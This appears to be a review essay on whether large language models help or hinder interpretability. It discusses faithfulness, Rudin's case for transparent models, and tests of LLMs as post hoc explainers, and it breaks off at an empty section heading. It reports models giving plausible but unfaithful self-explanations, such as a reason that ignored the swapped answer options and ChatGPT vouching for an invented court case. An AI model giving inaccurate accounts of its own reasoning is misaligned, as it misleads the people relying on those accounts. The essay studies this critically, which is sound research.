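# Do very large language models hinder interpretability, or can they serve it by generating explanations?

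## What it means to interpret a model, and why size raises the question

Interpretability research is the study of what a trained machine learning model has learned and why it gives the outputs it gives. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are among the hardest to inspect because each one consists of billions of numbers that no person chose. But they can also write fluent explanations of almost anything, including data, other models and their own answers. Whether these explanations can make up for the difficulty of inspecting the models depends on how the models work and on what an explanation has to achieve.

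### How a large language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters that may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what the token might mean, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design that underlies all modern large language models, each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step mixes in information from other tokens, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. The feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector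 separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for each further token, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

The numbers that fix how the layers transform the vectors are the model's parameters. Once training ends they stay the same for every input. What changes with the input is the activations. A neuron is one numerical unit inside the network, its activation is the value it takes while the network processes a given text, and researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of values at one layer. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) writes the feed-forward step as

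$$h = \text{act}(\tilde{h}\,W_1)\cdot W_2$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the incoming vector, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are large tables of parameters, and "act" is a simple non-linear function. The neurons are the entries of the list that comes out of "act", before the multiplication by $W_2$.

People choose the architecture, the data and the objective, but an automatic training procedure sets the parameters in those tables. It starts with random parameters, runs the model on some text, and adjusts every parameter a little to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, and later rounds of training use human ratings of the model's answers.

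This makes the opacity of these models rather odd. Keller and Eisenmann analyze it using the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed to study the brain: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical system that carries it out. For a language model, engineers understand the hardware completely, wrote the program that does the matrix multiplications, and set the objective. They still cannot predict many of the model's abilities from this knowledge, because the procedure of interest depends on how billions of parameters act together. Every parameter can be read, but reading a hundred billion of them at one per second would take a person over three thousand years and would not explain how they work together.

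### Two definitions of interpretability

The word "interpretability" has no agreed definition. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that many papers called their models interpretable without stating what that meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. Two later definitions matter for language models. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) uses a narrow one, in which a model is interpretable to the extent that a given person can understand its decisions from the model alone. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define the field more broadly as extracting relevant knowledge from models, where knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem that audience has chosen. The relevant knowledge for a doctor diagnosing one patient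 therefore differs from that for an engineer who suspects an image classifier of racial discrimination.

Under the narrow definition, no explanation from a separate system could make a model more interpretable, so the definition alone would rule out language models serving interpretability by explaining. The wide definition leaves the question open, but it needs a safeguard, since a worthless explanation can also feel like insight. Murdoch and colleagues supply one with "descriptive accuracy", the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures what the model has learned. With this requirement added to the wide definition, interpretability is the degree to which people can obtain correct and relevant knowledge of what a model has learned and why it gives its outputs.

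### One loan application, two models

Take an invented rule list for loan decisions:

1. If the applicant missed more than two payments in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant's debts exceed half of their yearly income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

An applicant with one missed payment and debts of 60% of income passes the first line and fails the second. Anyone can work this out by hand and see which facts play no part, such as the applicant's age or postcode. The applicant also knows which figure to dispute. This is a transparent model, meaning one simple enough in form that a person can follow the whole path from input to output.

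Suppose a large language model is given the same applicant's details and outputs "refuse". Computing that word takes billions of multiplications, and there is no equivalent of the rule list's second line to point to. When asked for the reason, the model generates a sentence saying that the applicant's debts are too high relative to income. The rule list gave the same reason, but there the reason was the computation itself. The model's sentence is more text from further runs of the same token-by-token process, and nothing about that process guarantees that the debt ratio had any influence on the word "refuse".

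The generated sentence is a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the fact for a model that is not itself transparent. Such explanations are older than language models. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, describe surrogate methods, which fit a small linear model or decision tree to a large model's behaviour around a single case and use it as the explanation. Lipton observes that people can also explain their decisions, although nobody can trace the workings of their brains, so anyone who calls people interpretable on that ground has already accepted post hoc explanation as a form of interpretability.

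Transparent models come in several families. A rule list is a chain of if-then conditions that a person reads from the top until one applies. A decision tree arranges conditions as branching questions, so that each case follows one path down to a prediction. An additive model computes a separate contribution from each feature of the input and adds the contributions up:

$$\text{prediction} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i)$$

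where $b$ is a fixed baseline, $x_i$ is the value of the $i$-th feature, and $f_i$ is the function that turns that value into a contribution.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) points out that a person can plot each feature's function $f$ as a curve and see how that feature affects the prediction. If every curve is a straight line, the model is linear.

None of these has to be written by hand. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) includes a complete model that an algorithm learned from Florida court data. The model predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and no arrest for everyone else. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic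 regression, a relative of the linear model, and cited interpretability as a motive.

However, a simple form does not guarantee that a model is easy to interpret. A rule list can run to thousands of lines, and Lipton argues that unwieldy lists and deep trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a short model can mislead. In his example, a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. A person can therefore read the coefficient correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

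### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and it is faithful if it matches what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) noted that an explanation can have either property without the other, and complained that researchers kept confusing the two.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give an example of explanations that are plausible but look unfaithful. The prompt asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" makes sense, with (A) for no and (B) for yes. The model answered (B), and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player of Silva's skill could certainly take one. When the two options were swapped, the model answered (B) again, which now meant no, and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, and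 midfielders like Silva do not. Either explanation might satisfy a reader who knows little about football. Only the order of the options had changed, and neither explanation mentions it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, stress that the same model can answer an identical prompt differently from one run to the next, so one pair of answers is weak evidence and a proper test needs many such pairs.

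An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. Suppose a model refuses loans to people whose surnames begin with Z, and its explanation is "because the surname begins with Z". Nobody would accept that as a reason to refuse a loan, but it is faithful, and the bank's auditor needs to know it.

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history alone. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate model that used race could imitate the predictions fairly well. The surrogate would then wrongly attribute the original model's predictions to race.

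Reading an explanation does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges can only measure plausibility, because people who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also doubt that perfect faithfulness exists, since every explanation leaves something out, and they propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and kind of input. The difficulty of judging faithfulness matters more for language models than for older methods, because a language model's output looks like a person giving reasons rather than the statistics a surrogate produces, and the model's training rewards text that people rate highly. In 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues called models' explanations of their own answers highly plausible but questionably faithful.

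### What a language model can explain

"A language model explains" can mean three different jobs. They are worth keeping apart because different evidence would show the explanation wrong in each.

A bank might give a language model ten years of loan records and ask what the defaulters had in common. The model is then explaining a dataset, and its opacity does not matter because anyone can check its answer against the records. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2024 position paper by Singh, Inala and colleagues, treats explaining datasets as a separate branch of interpretability.

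Or the bank might already use another neural network to score applicants, and ask the language model to describe how that network behaves. Here the network is the target model and the language model is the explainer model. People can test the description against the target itself, either by using the description to predict the target's scores for new applicants, or by changing the target's inputs or neurons and checking whether it responds as described.

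In the loan example above, the same model was both the target and the explainer. Its statement of why it gave its answer is a self-explanation. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, is similar. People can run experiments here too, for instance by swapping options, but they have no second system's account to compare with the model's own, and asking the model again only produces more text of the same kind.

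Confabulation, a specific claim in a generated explanation that sounds right but is false, can undermine all three jobs. But success at one job is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a model could describe the loan records correctly and still give a false account of why it refused the next applicant.

### Two meanings of "complex"

*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives the usual argument that size makes models opaque. People can easily trace the outputs of linear regression and decision trees to structure and data, but a language model's billions of parameters and many layers can make this relationship too complicated for humans to understand. Zhao and colleagues also wrote in 2023 that larger models are harder to interpret, and added that explaining them takes more computing power.

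But a system can be complex either because it has many parts or because no short description of it exists at any level. The first million digits of pi have many parts but a very short description, since a program of a few lines can print them all. The results of a million coin tosses have just as many parts, but almost certainly no description much shorter than the list itself. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) includes this measure in its account of what makes a model interpretable.

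The number of parameters doesn't determine whether a trained language model is more like pi or more like the coin tosses. That has to be tested, and the answer may depend on which parts one looks at. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them (the superposition hypothesis). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire and collaborators, offers some evidence of hidden order. It presents a method that splits a language model's parameters into simple subcomponents, only a small fraction of which are needed to account for the model's behaviour on any one input. The method checks this by switching off many of the remaining subcomponents, including in combinations that an adversarial search picks to break the behaviour. These subcomponents are not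 yet a description that a person can read, but one would hope to find simple pieces like them if such a description existed.

### The question and four answers

As language models have grown, they have gained more parts than anyone can inspect one by one, but they have also become better at writing explanations. This raises the question of whether very large models hinder interpretability or can serve it through the explanations they generate.

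Some researchers argue that very large language models hinder interpretability, because the models are too large to inspect and their fluent explanations hide how little anyone knows about the underlying computation. Others argue that the models can serve interpretability, because they can describe in plain words patterns in data and in networks that earlier methods could only show as scores and charts. A further group would use the large model to build a small transparent one, which then makes the decisions without it. Some also deny that complexity and interpretability are opposed, since a network with a vast number of parts may still have a correct description, at the right level, that a person can follow.

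## The case that large models work against interpretability

The best-known argument for this view predates ChatGPT and concerns other kinds of model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to the common practice of training a black box model for decisions about bail, parole or credit and then building a second model to explain it. By "black box" she meant a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or kept secret by its owner. A language model that explains another model's decisions takes the place of that second model, so her objections apply to it too, and at least one applies more strongly.

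### Why a simple explanation is wrong somewhere

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong." Let $f$ be the black box and $g$ a simple model that serves as its explanation. If $g$ gives the same output as $f$ for every possible input, then $g$ can replace $f$. If the two differ on some inputs, $g$ is wrong about $f$ for those inputs. So as long as anyone still needs the black box, its simple explanation is wrong about part of what it does.

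Suppose a bank's black-box model decides 10,000 loan applications, and a simple model built to explain it agrees with 9,000 of those decisions and gets the other 1,000 wrong. Rudin concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, people cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box.

The 1,000 mismatches are arguably the smaller problem, because the bank can find them by comparing the two outputs for each applicant. That comparison doesn't show how many of the 9,000 matches are right for the wrong reason, as with the surrogate that used race to imitate a model built on age and criminal history. A high rate of agreement can also be nearly useless. If the bank's model refuses 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants, the rule "approve everyone" agrees with it 90% of the time but is wrong about every refusal, and refusals are the decisions people contest.

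When a language model writes the explanation, it is hard even to get an agreement figure like 90%. A surrogate outputs a prediction for each applicant, so anyone can count how many match the original model's. An explanation such as "the applicant's debts are too high relative to income" sets no threshold and covers no other applicant, so somebody has to turn it into a rule before matches can be counted.

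However, Rudin assumes in her dilemma that an explanation has to stand in for the whole model. An explanation of one decision can be short and completely true. In her own appendix, she describes a credit model that refuses a loan if the applicant meets any one of hundreds of conditions, such as having a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent accounts. The full model might fill several pages, but the single condition that an applicant met is a correct and sufficient reason for the refusal. The form of this model guarantees that. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so somebody has to establish by experiment that a short reason for one of their decisions is true. The dilemma therefore shows that no short explanation of an opaque model can be taken on trust, but not that every one is false.

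### COMPAS and the short rule list

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its vendor does not publish the formula. She compares it with the three-rule list described earlier, which uses only age, sex and number of prior offences.

The measurements come from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for the rule list that minimizes

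$$\frac{\text{number of wrong predictions}}{n} + \lambda K$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the training data, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\lambda$ is the price of each rule. With $\lambda = 0.005$ and 6,217 people, an extra rule has to correct about 31 predictions to earn its place. The algorithm builds lists one rule at a time. For each partial list it computes a bound on how good any continuation could be, and it drops the partial list if that bound is no better than the best complete list so far. Once no partial lists remain, the best complete list is provably optimal for the training data. According to Rudin, this takes under a minute on the Florida records.

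Those records cover 6,907 people in Broward County who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The researchers split the records into ten parts and tested on each in turn. On average, the rule lists correctly predicted whether a person would face a new charge within two years in 66.5% of cases, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Both figures varied by about two percentage points between parts, so the two methods performed about equally well. Both were rather weak predictors, since 46% of the people did face a new charge and predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time.

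Both methods also wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. The rule list has so few inputs that anyone can look for the cause. Angelino and colleagues point out that Black defendants in these data tended to be younger and had more past crimes on average (4.4 against 2.6). They claim that people can argue about the rule list's fairness far more easily when they can read it, but they do not claim that it is fair.

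Complexity also causes practical problems that accuracy tables do not show. Rudin notes that clerks make typing errors entering the COMPAS factors. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. A judge also cannot see what a score from such a complex model omits. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

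But COMPAS is poor evidence about complex models such as neural networks. Rudin herself says that experts designed it without any standard machine learning algorithm, and that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. It is a black box only because it is secret. The comparison shows that its 130 factors and its secrecy did not make it more accurate on these data.

### Many models, equally good

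Better evidence on complexity comes from credit scoring. In 2018 FICO released loan data for a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of model on these data, which have 23 features per applicant. Five of its results follow, with the variation over ten test splits.

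| Model | How it predicts | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Combines many decision trees | 69.7% ± 1.7 |
| Neural network | Eight layers of neurons | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Boosted trees | Adds up trees that correct one another | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Logistic regression | Weighs and adds the features | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | Combines several small additive scores | 73.8% ± 2.0 |

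The transparent additive risk model at the bottom does at least as well as the rest. A single decision tree with seven end points, which an algorithm found in eight seconds, also reached about 72%. The organizers had not expected a transparent model to compete.

Rudin attributes such results to the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's term for when many different models of the same dataset are about equally accurate. This happens with many datasets. The Rashomon set is the set of models in a given class that perform nearly as well as the best one. If this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

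The important premise of the mathematical version is that every model in the complex class has a simple model within some distance $\delta$, where distance measures how far apart two models' predictions are. If four balls of radius $\delta$ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each contains a simple model, so there are at least four different simple models that are nearly as accurate as the best complex one. The larger the Rashomon set, the more balls fit.

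Noise in the outcomes tends to make the set large. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a later illness. A complex model can fit these accidents in its training data and then do badly on new applicants, so the analyst has to use a simpler class of models, a larger share of which perform about equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) uses this to argue against Breiman, who coined the term "Rashomon effect" but still believed that accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin thinks the decision-tree software of the 1980s misled him, because it used shortcuts and often missed the best small trees.

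The noise argument also strengthens the case against post hoc explanation. Loan outcomes are noisy, but a fixed black box usually gives the same applicant the same score each time. So Rudin and colleagues expect a simple model that imitates a chosen black box to lose fidelity, even where a simple model trained on the real outcomes would lose no accuracy. On this account, a bank that wants a readable model is better off training it on loan outcomes than on its neural network's scores. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the argument, because it applies even when people are careful with explanations.

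Readable models can also be more accurate, because people can spot mistakes in the data behind them. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from repair tickets and electrical records, some of them more than a century old. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came when power engineers looked at the simple models, noticed things that made no sense, and helped the team correct the data.

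### Where the evidence stops

Rudin still holds her position on data of this kind. She told the April conference of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often simply wrong (INFORMS, 2026). Others still teach the trade-off. Mumuni and Mumuni plot accuracy and interpretability as opposing trends in their 2025 survey, although they add that simple models compete well on simpler problems.

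Nearly all of Rudin's evidence comes from tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, such as age or number of missed payments. She concedes that enormously complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, and explains this by calling both "non-noisy" problems, in which the input determines the answer, as a photograph determines whether it contains a chair.

That account fits photographs better than text. Many different words can reasonably follow "The weather today is", so predicting the next word is noisy by Rudin's own definition, yet large networks still outperform simple models at it. The likelier explanation is that the other premise fails. No rule list short enough to read performs nearly as well as a model that can summarize a contract or translate a poem, so even a large Rashomon set would contain no simple models.

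Rudin more or less accepts this gap. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an AIhub interview by Scallan (2026), she still argued that people do not need black boxes. But she also said that nobody yet has any idea how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. In another interview, Gulan (2026), she called natural language processing the toughest frontier.

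Her argument therefore applies in full to a bank that feeds application forms into a language model and prints out the model's reasons, because the bank could probably have used a scorecard. Her argument doesn't apply to someone who needs a contract summarized, since there is no transparent summarizer to use instead.

### Sarkar's "exoplanations"

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, makes an argument specifically about language models in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024). He starts from the fact that when a model explains its own answer, as in the loan example, it is predicting more text. It does not look up which parameters or activations produced the answer, or which training data shaped them. The text has the form of an explanation because the training data contain many explanations.

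Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt does not help. The request may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the part labelled as an explanation is still not grounded in the model's mechanism. He also rejects the words "justification" and "rationalization" because they suggest that the model has reflected on what it did. He proposes "exoplanation" for a statement that looks like an explanation of an output but comes from outside the process that produced it. An exoplanation may be true or false, and it warrants no more trust than the output it accompanies.

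His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that it could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. This answer came from the same process that had invented the case, so it could raise the lawyer's confidence but gave him no further evidence that the case existed.

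Sarkar goes further and calls it theoretically impossible for an explanation to reflect the earlier computation if the model has no access to information about that computation. This condition is doubtful. When a transformer writes an explanation in the same conversation, its attention steps draw on vectors that the network computed for the earlier tokens, including those from which it produced the answer, so the model has access to traces of the earlier computation. The design doesn't force the model to use these traces, or to report them correctly if it does, so experiments are needed to determine whether self-explanations are ever faithful. Sarkar's earlier point that nobody can recognize a faithful explanation just by reading it still holds.

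A common reply is that people rationalize their decisions too, which is close to Lipton's point about human explanations. Sarkar agrees that human explanations rarely describe a mechanism but still serve everyday needs. Often the listener wants to know whether a decision is *justified*, and can judge the reasons regardless of their source. If a language model generates the explanation that a bridge design is unsafe because a beam is too thin, an engineer can check this by measuring the beam.

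The reply fails when the question is about the cause of a decision. A manager who rejects applicants because of their race can always give another reason, so a sensible investigator would look at the pattern of rejections as well as the manager's statement. The comparison with people is fair, but it supports being suspicious of explanations from both people and models, so it gives no reason to accept a model's account of why it refused a loan.

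### An opaque explainer for an opaque model

When a language model explains a model that people cannot understand, they have to trust a second model that they also cannot understand. A third model could explain the second, but it would need explaining too. Rudin made a modest version of this point about ordinary surrogates in 2019, writing that anyone who adds an explanation model to a black box has two models to troubleshoot. A language model used as the explainer may be millions of times larger than the model it explains.

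The regress stops wherever people can check an explanation without trusting its source. People can look up a court case without understanding ChatGPT, and the New York lawyers would have found the problem in minutes if they had searched a legal database. Sarkar gives the example of a system that writes spreadsheet formulas. The user needs an explanation of the formula, which they can test on a few cells. Rudin similarly told AIhub that black boxes are acceptable for outlining organs in medical scans, because a person can correct the outline afterwards.

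This answer is sound, but it requires somebody to check the explanations, and the check has to test the actual claim. Looking up the applicant's debts confirms that they are high, but to find out whether they caused the refusal, somebody has to change the debts in the input and see whether the output changes. Nobody will do this by hand for 10,000 decisions. An ordinary program can run such tests, but if the bank uses another language model to judge the explanations, it is again trusting something it cannot inspect.

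### Less reason to build something readable

The remaining worry is that large language models weaken the incentive to build interpretable systems. A bank that has to explain why it refused someone credit could build a transparent scorecard, or it could keep its black box and attach a generated explanation to each letter. Language models have made those explanations very cheap to produce. If regulators and customers accept them, the bank has little reason to pay for a scorecard.

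Rudin anticipated this problem with older methods. She noted that the European Union's data protection law, as then understood, required an explanation but not an interpretable model, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate. By 2024 she and her colleagues were arguing that explanations attached to black boxes let companies appear open while protecting their secrets. A letter may cite "factors A and B" when other factors decided the case, and the recipient has no way to tell.

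She proposed a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, which would at least force them to try some. The 2024 paper adds exceptions, including tasks where nobody needs a reason and tasks for which no practical interpretable model exists. The second exception would presumably cover most uses of language models to write or summarize text. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted at length in Guillaud's *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026), supports a similar legal requirement but acknowledges that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that they could apply in their head.

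That obstacle is older than chatbots, which weakens the claim that fluent explanations are to blame. In 2018, Rudin complained about companies selling secret scores and universities training students in deep learning instead of interpretable methods. Language models may have weakened an already weak incentive, but none of these papers measures by how much. The worry also depends on generated text being convincing enough to satisfy the people who receive it, which user studies can test.

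## The case that large models can serve interpretability by explaining

Some systems have no transparent replacement, so Rudin's remedy of building a transparent model instead does not help people who have to understand them. The older tools for explaining such systems mostly produce scores and charts, and even data scientists often have trouble using these tools. In their 2024 position paper, Singh and colleagues argue that language models can do better because they can explain in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions.

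### What the position paper claims

Murdoch and colleagues, including Singh, define interpretability broadly as extracting relevant knowledge. The position paper applies this definition both to interpreting a language model and to using one to explain something else, which makes the thesis easier to defend than it sounds. Under this definition, a model that correctly describes a pattern in a hospital's records has served interpretability, even if people understand the model itself no better.

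Singh and colleagues see two opportunities. The first is that large models can explain in natural language, which people already know how to read. A sentence can describe a pattern roughly or in detail, including patterns in material such as DNA that few people can read directly. The second is that users can interact with the model, for example by asking why it didn't choose option (A) or requesting a related example. The paper cites interviews in which decision-makers, including physicians and policymakers, strongly preferred explanations they could question in a dialogue. This is evidence that people want such explanations, but not that the answers would be true. Interaction could also make checking easier, because a system can split a long explanation into many small calls to the model and a person can audit each one.

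The paper also concedes two dangers. The first is that the models may hallucinate, which here means making up an explanation. The second is that the models are large and opaque, and companies often make them more opaque by selling access through an interface that hides the parameters, which rules out any method that needs them.

Singh and colleagues mostly address hallucination by testing what the model generates. They describe iPrompt, which searches for a sentence describing a pattern in a dataset, puts that sentence into a language model's prompt, and measures whether the model can then predict the pattern accurately. A fluent but false description should fail this test. They also hope that language models may soon provide "the holy grail of interpretability", meaning explanations that reliably convey extremely complex information to everyone.

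### What words can express that scores cannot

Suppose a bank's neural network reads loan applications, each with a short note from the applicant. It rejects a baker who wrote that her income "varies by season". A list of feature weights might assign 0.5 to her debts, 0.3 to her income and 0.1 to missed payments. A saliency map, which shades each part of an input by how strongly it affected the output, might darken the words "varies by season". A language model could instead write: "Her debts led to the rejection only because her income is irregular. With the same debts and a steady salary, the bank's network would have approved her."

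A list of feature weights gives each feature one number, so it can't show that one input matters only in combination with another. A saliency map shows which words had an effect, but not what the effect was. A written explanation can describe the combination and say what would have changed the outcome.

But the sentence also makes more claims that could be false. The weights come from a fixed procedure run on the network, whereas a language model can write the sentence without measuring anything. The bank can test the sentence by running the network again with a steady salary and the same debts.

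### Explaining another model from outside

*Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether a language model, here GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, can work out what drives another model from its inputs and outputs. The target models were a logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on each of four tabular datasets with 4 to 13 features.

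The method for explaining one prediction was to make many slightly altered copies of the input, run the target model on all of them, and put a small sample, typically 16, into a prompt. Letters replaced the feature names, so a line of the prompt read "A = 0.427, B = 0.016, ..." followed by the target's output of 0 or 1. The prompt then included a question about which features mattered most and instructions for the language model to reason first and give a ranking on the last line.

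One variation of the prompt listed the changes in each feature instead of the raw values, which helped. Another told the language model to compare rises and falls feature by feature and score each feature out of 100. A third gave it four worked examples with rankings from an existing explanation method, and it could then imitate that method's rankings fairly closely.

In one of their published prompts, the target's output stayed the same in every sample where feature A rose, and changed in every sample where A fell. Feature C showed the opposite pattern. The language model described both patterns and correctly ranked the features A, C, B, D. In another prompt, B happened to fall in every sample where A rose, so B looked just as influential as A. The model ranked B second, although C mattered more. Coincidences like this are common with so few samples.

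On average, the language models named the most important feature correctly 72.19% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 15% of the time on these datasets, so the models were clearly getting information from the samples. Still, the figure needs several qualifications.

The paper's abstract attributes the average to two kinds of target model, but the plot behind it covers only logistic regression. The right answer there is known because it is the feature with the largest coefficient. That coefficient is the same for every input, so all 100 test cases in a dataset share one right answer, and the average is based on only four right answers. GPT-4's accuracy with the plainest prompt also varied widely, from 100% on the credit data and 99% on the Blood dataset to 72% on the Adult dataset and 1% on the recidivism data. The 1% is weaker evidence against GPT-4 than it looks, since two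 features had almost identical coefficients and GPT-4 tended to list them alphabetically.

For the neural networks, nobody knows the correct ranking, so Kroeger and colleagues added noise to the feature each method selected and measured how much the target network's predicted probability changed. On the Adult dataset, the change was 0.16 for the feature GPT-4 selected with the plainest prompt, 0.03 for a random feature, and 0.23 for the one selected by LIME, an older surrogate method. On the other three datasets, GPT-4 came close to LIME.

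LIME also found the top feature of the logistic regressions 99% to 100% of the time, so the language model was not the best tool for this job. LIME used many more samples, though, and with only 16 it did worse than the language models on the neural networks. It gets better with more samples, while the language models got worse when the prompt contained 64. The language models were also much worse at ranking features beyond the first. On three of the datasets, agreement with the true order fell from 0.72 for the top feature to 0.38 for the top four.

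Nobody graded the explanations, which is the most important omission given what Singh and colleagues hope for. A script extracted the ranking from the last line of each reply and discarded the reasoning above it. In one published reply, the language model wrote that any answer would be "purely speculative" and then listed the features with large changes. It ranked the right feature first, so the script would count this reply as a success at naming the top feature.

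### Later tests

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on real loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. The target models, a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees, each used 24 features under their real names. They gave the language model one applicant's details, the target's predicted probability of default and the actual outcome, and asked it to name the four features that contributed most to the prediction. They computed the correct answers with standard methods. For logistic regression, a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the applicant's value, so the correct answer can differ between applicants.

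The score was the share of the true top four that the language model named:

$$\text{Overlap@4} = \frac{|\hat{T} \cap T|}{4}$$

where $T$ is the true set and $\hat{T}$ is the language model's. Picking four of the 24 features at random would score about 17% on average. On the logistic regression, the three language models scored between 6% and 20%, and on the boosted trees between 10% and 23%. Two of them therefore did worse than chance on the simpler target. When Geng and colleagues added two applicants with their correct rankings to the prompt, the best scores rose to 52% and 38%.

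This doesn't refute the 2023 result, because the prompts contained very different evidence. Kroeger and colleagues hid the feature names and showed how the target behaved on nearby inputs. Geng and colleagues showed the names but only a single case, from which nobody could work out what the target does. The language models still produced an answer, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the models relied on general ideas about credit risk. A loan officer would probably find such an answer sensible, so an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the target. A stronger language model would not fix this problem, because the prompt lacks the necessary information.

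The obvious remedy is to let the language model run its own experiments. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) tested whether language models could work out the hidden rules of programs, formal languages and equations. When the models only received examples, their performance levelled off well below that of an ideal statistical reasoner. It improved when they could choose inputs and see the resulting outputs, which let them test edge cases. Models that only received examples often relied on false prior beliefs about the system or failed to take the observations into account. The first failure looks very much like what went wrong with the LendingClub loans, and the second may partly explain why 64 samples were worse than 16 in the 2023 test.

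### Letting other software do the measuring

A safer design uses ordinary software to compute the explanation and language only to request and report it. Singh and colleagues describe Talk2Model, a dialogue system for questioning a model that makes predictions from tabular data. The system answers plain-language questions by calling existing tools, such as one that calculates feature importance. A user could then ask a follow-up question, for example about a different group of applicants, without knowing which tool to run. The accuracy of the results depends on the tools, but the results do come from running the target model.

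Geng and colleagues tested a simple version of the reporting step. They gave the language models the correct ranking and asked for it back in a fixed format. The models made one error in 3,000 outputs, writing "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in the name of a feature. Geng and colleagues conclude that banks should use language models to narrate rankings that other methods compute. That seems sensible, but the test doesn't really support using the models to narrate, because the output was only a list of names. A model that copies a ranking perfectly could still add a false reason when it turns the ranking into a letter to the applicant.

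Interpreting a model sometimes requires background knowledge. Singh and colleagues describe work in which a language model reads the curves of an additive model as lists of numbers and points out surprising features. Suppose a curve shows credit risk dropping sharply at age 30. Ordinary software can find the drop, but recognizing that it is odd requires knowing roughly how risk normally changes with age. A person can check the curve to see whether the drop exists, so the language model's background knowledge can guide where people look without having to serve as evidence.

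### Agentic interpretability

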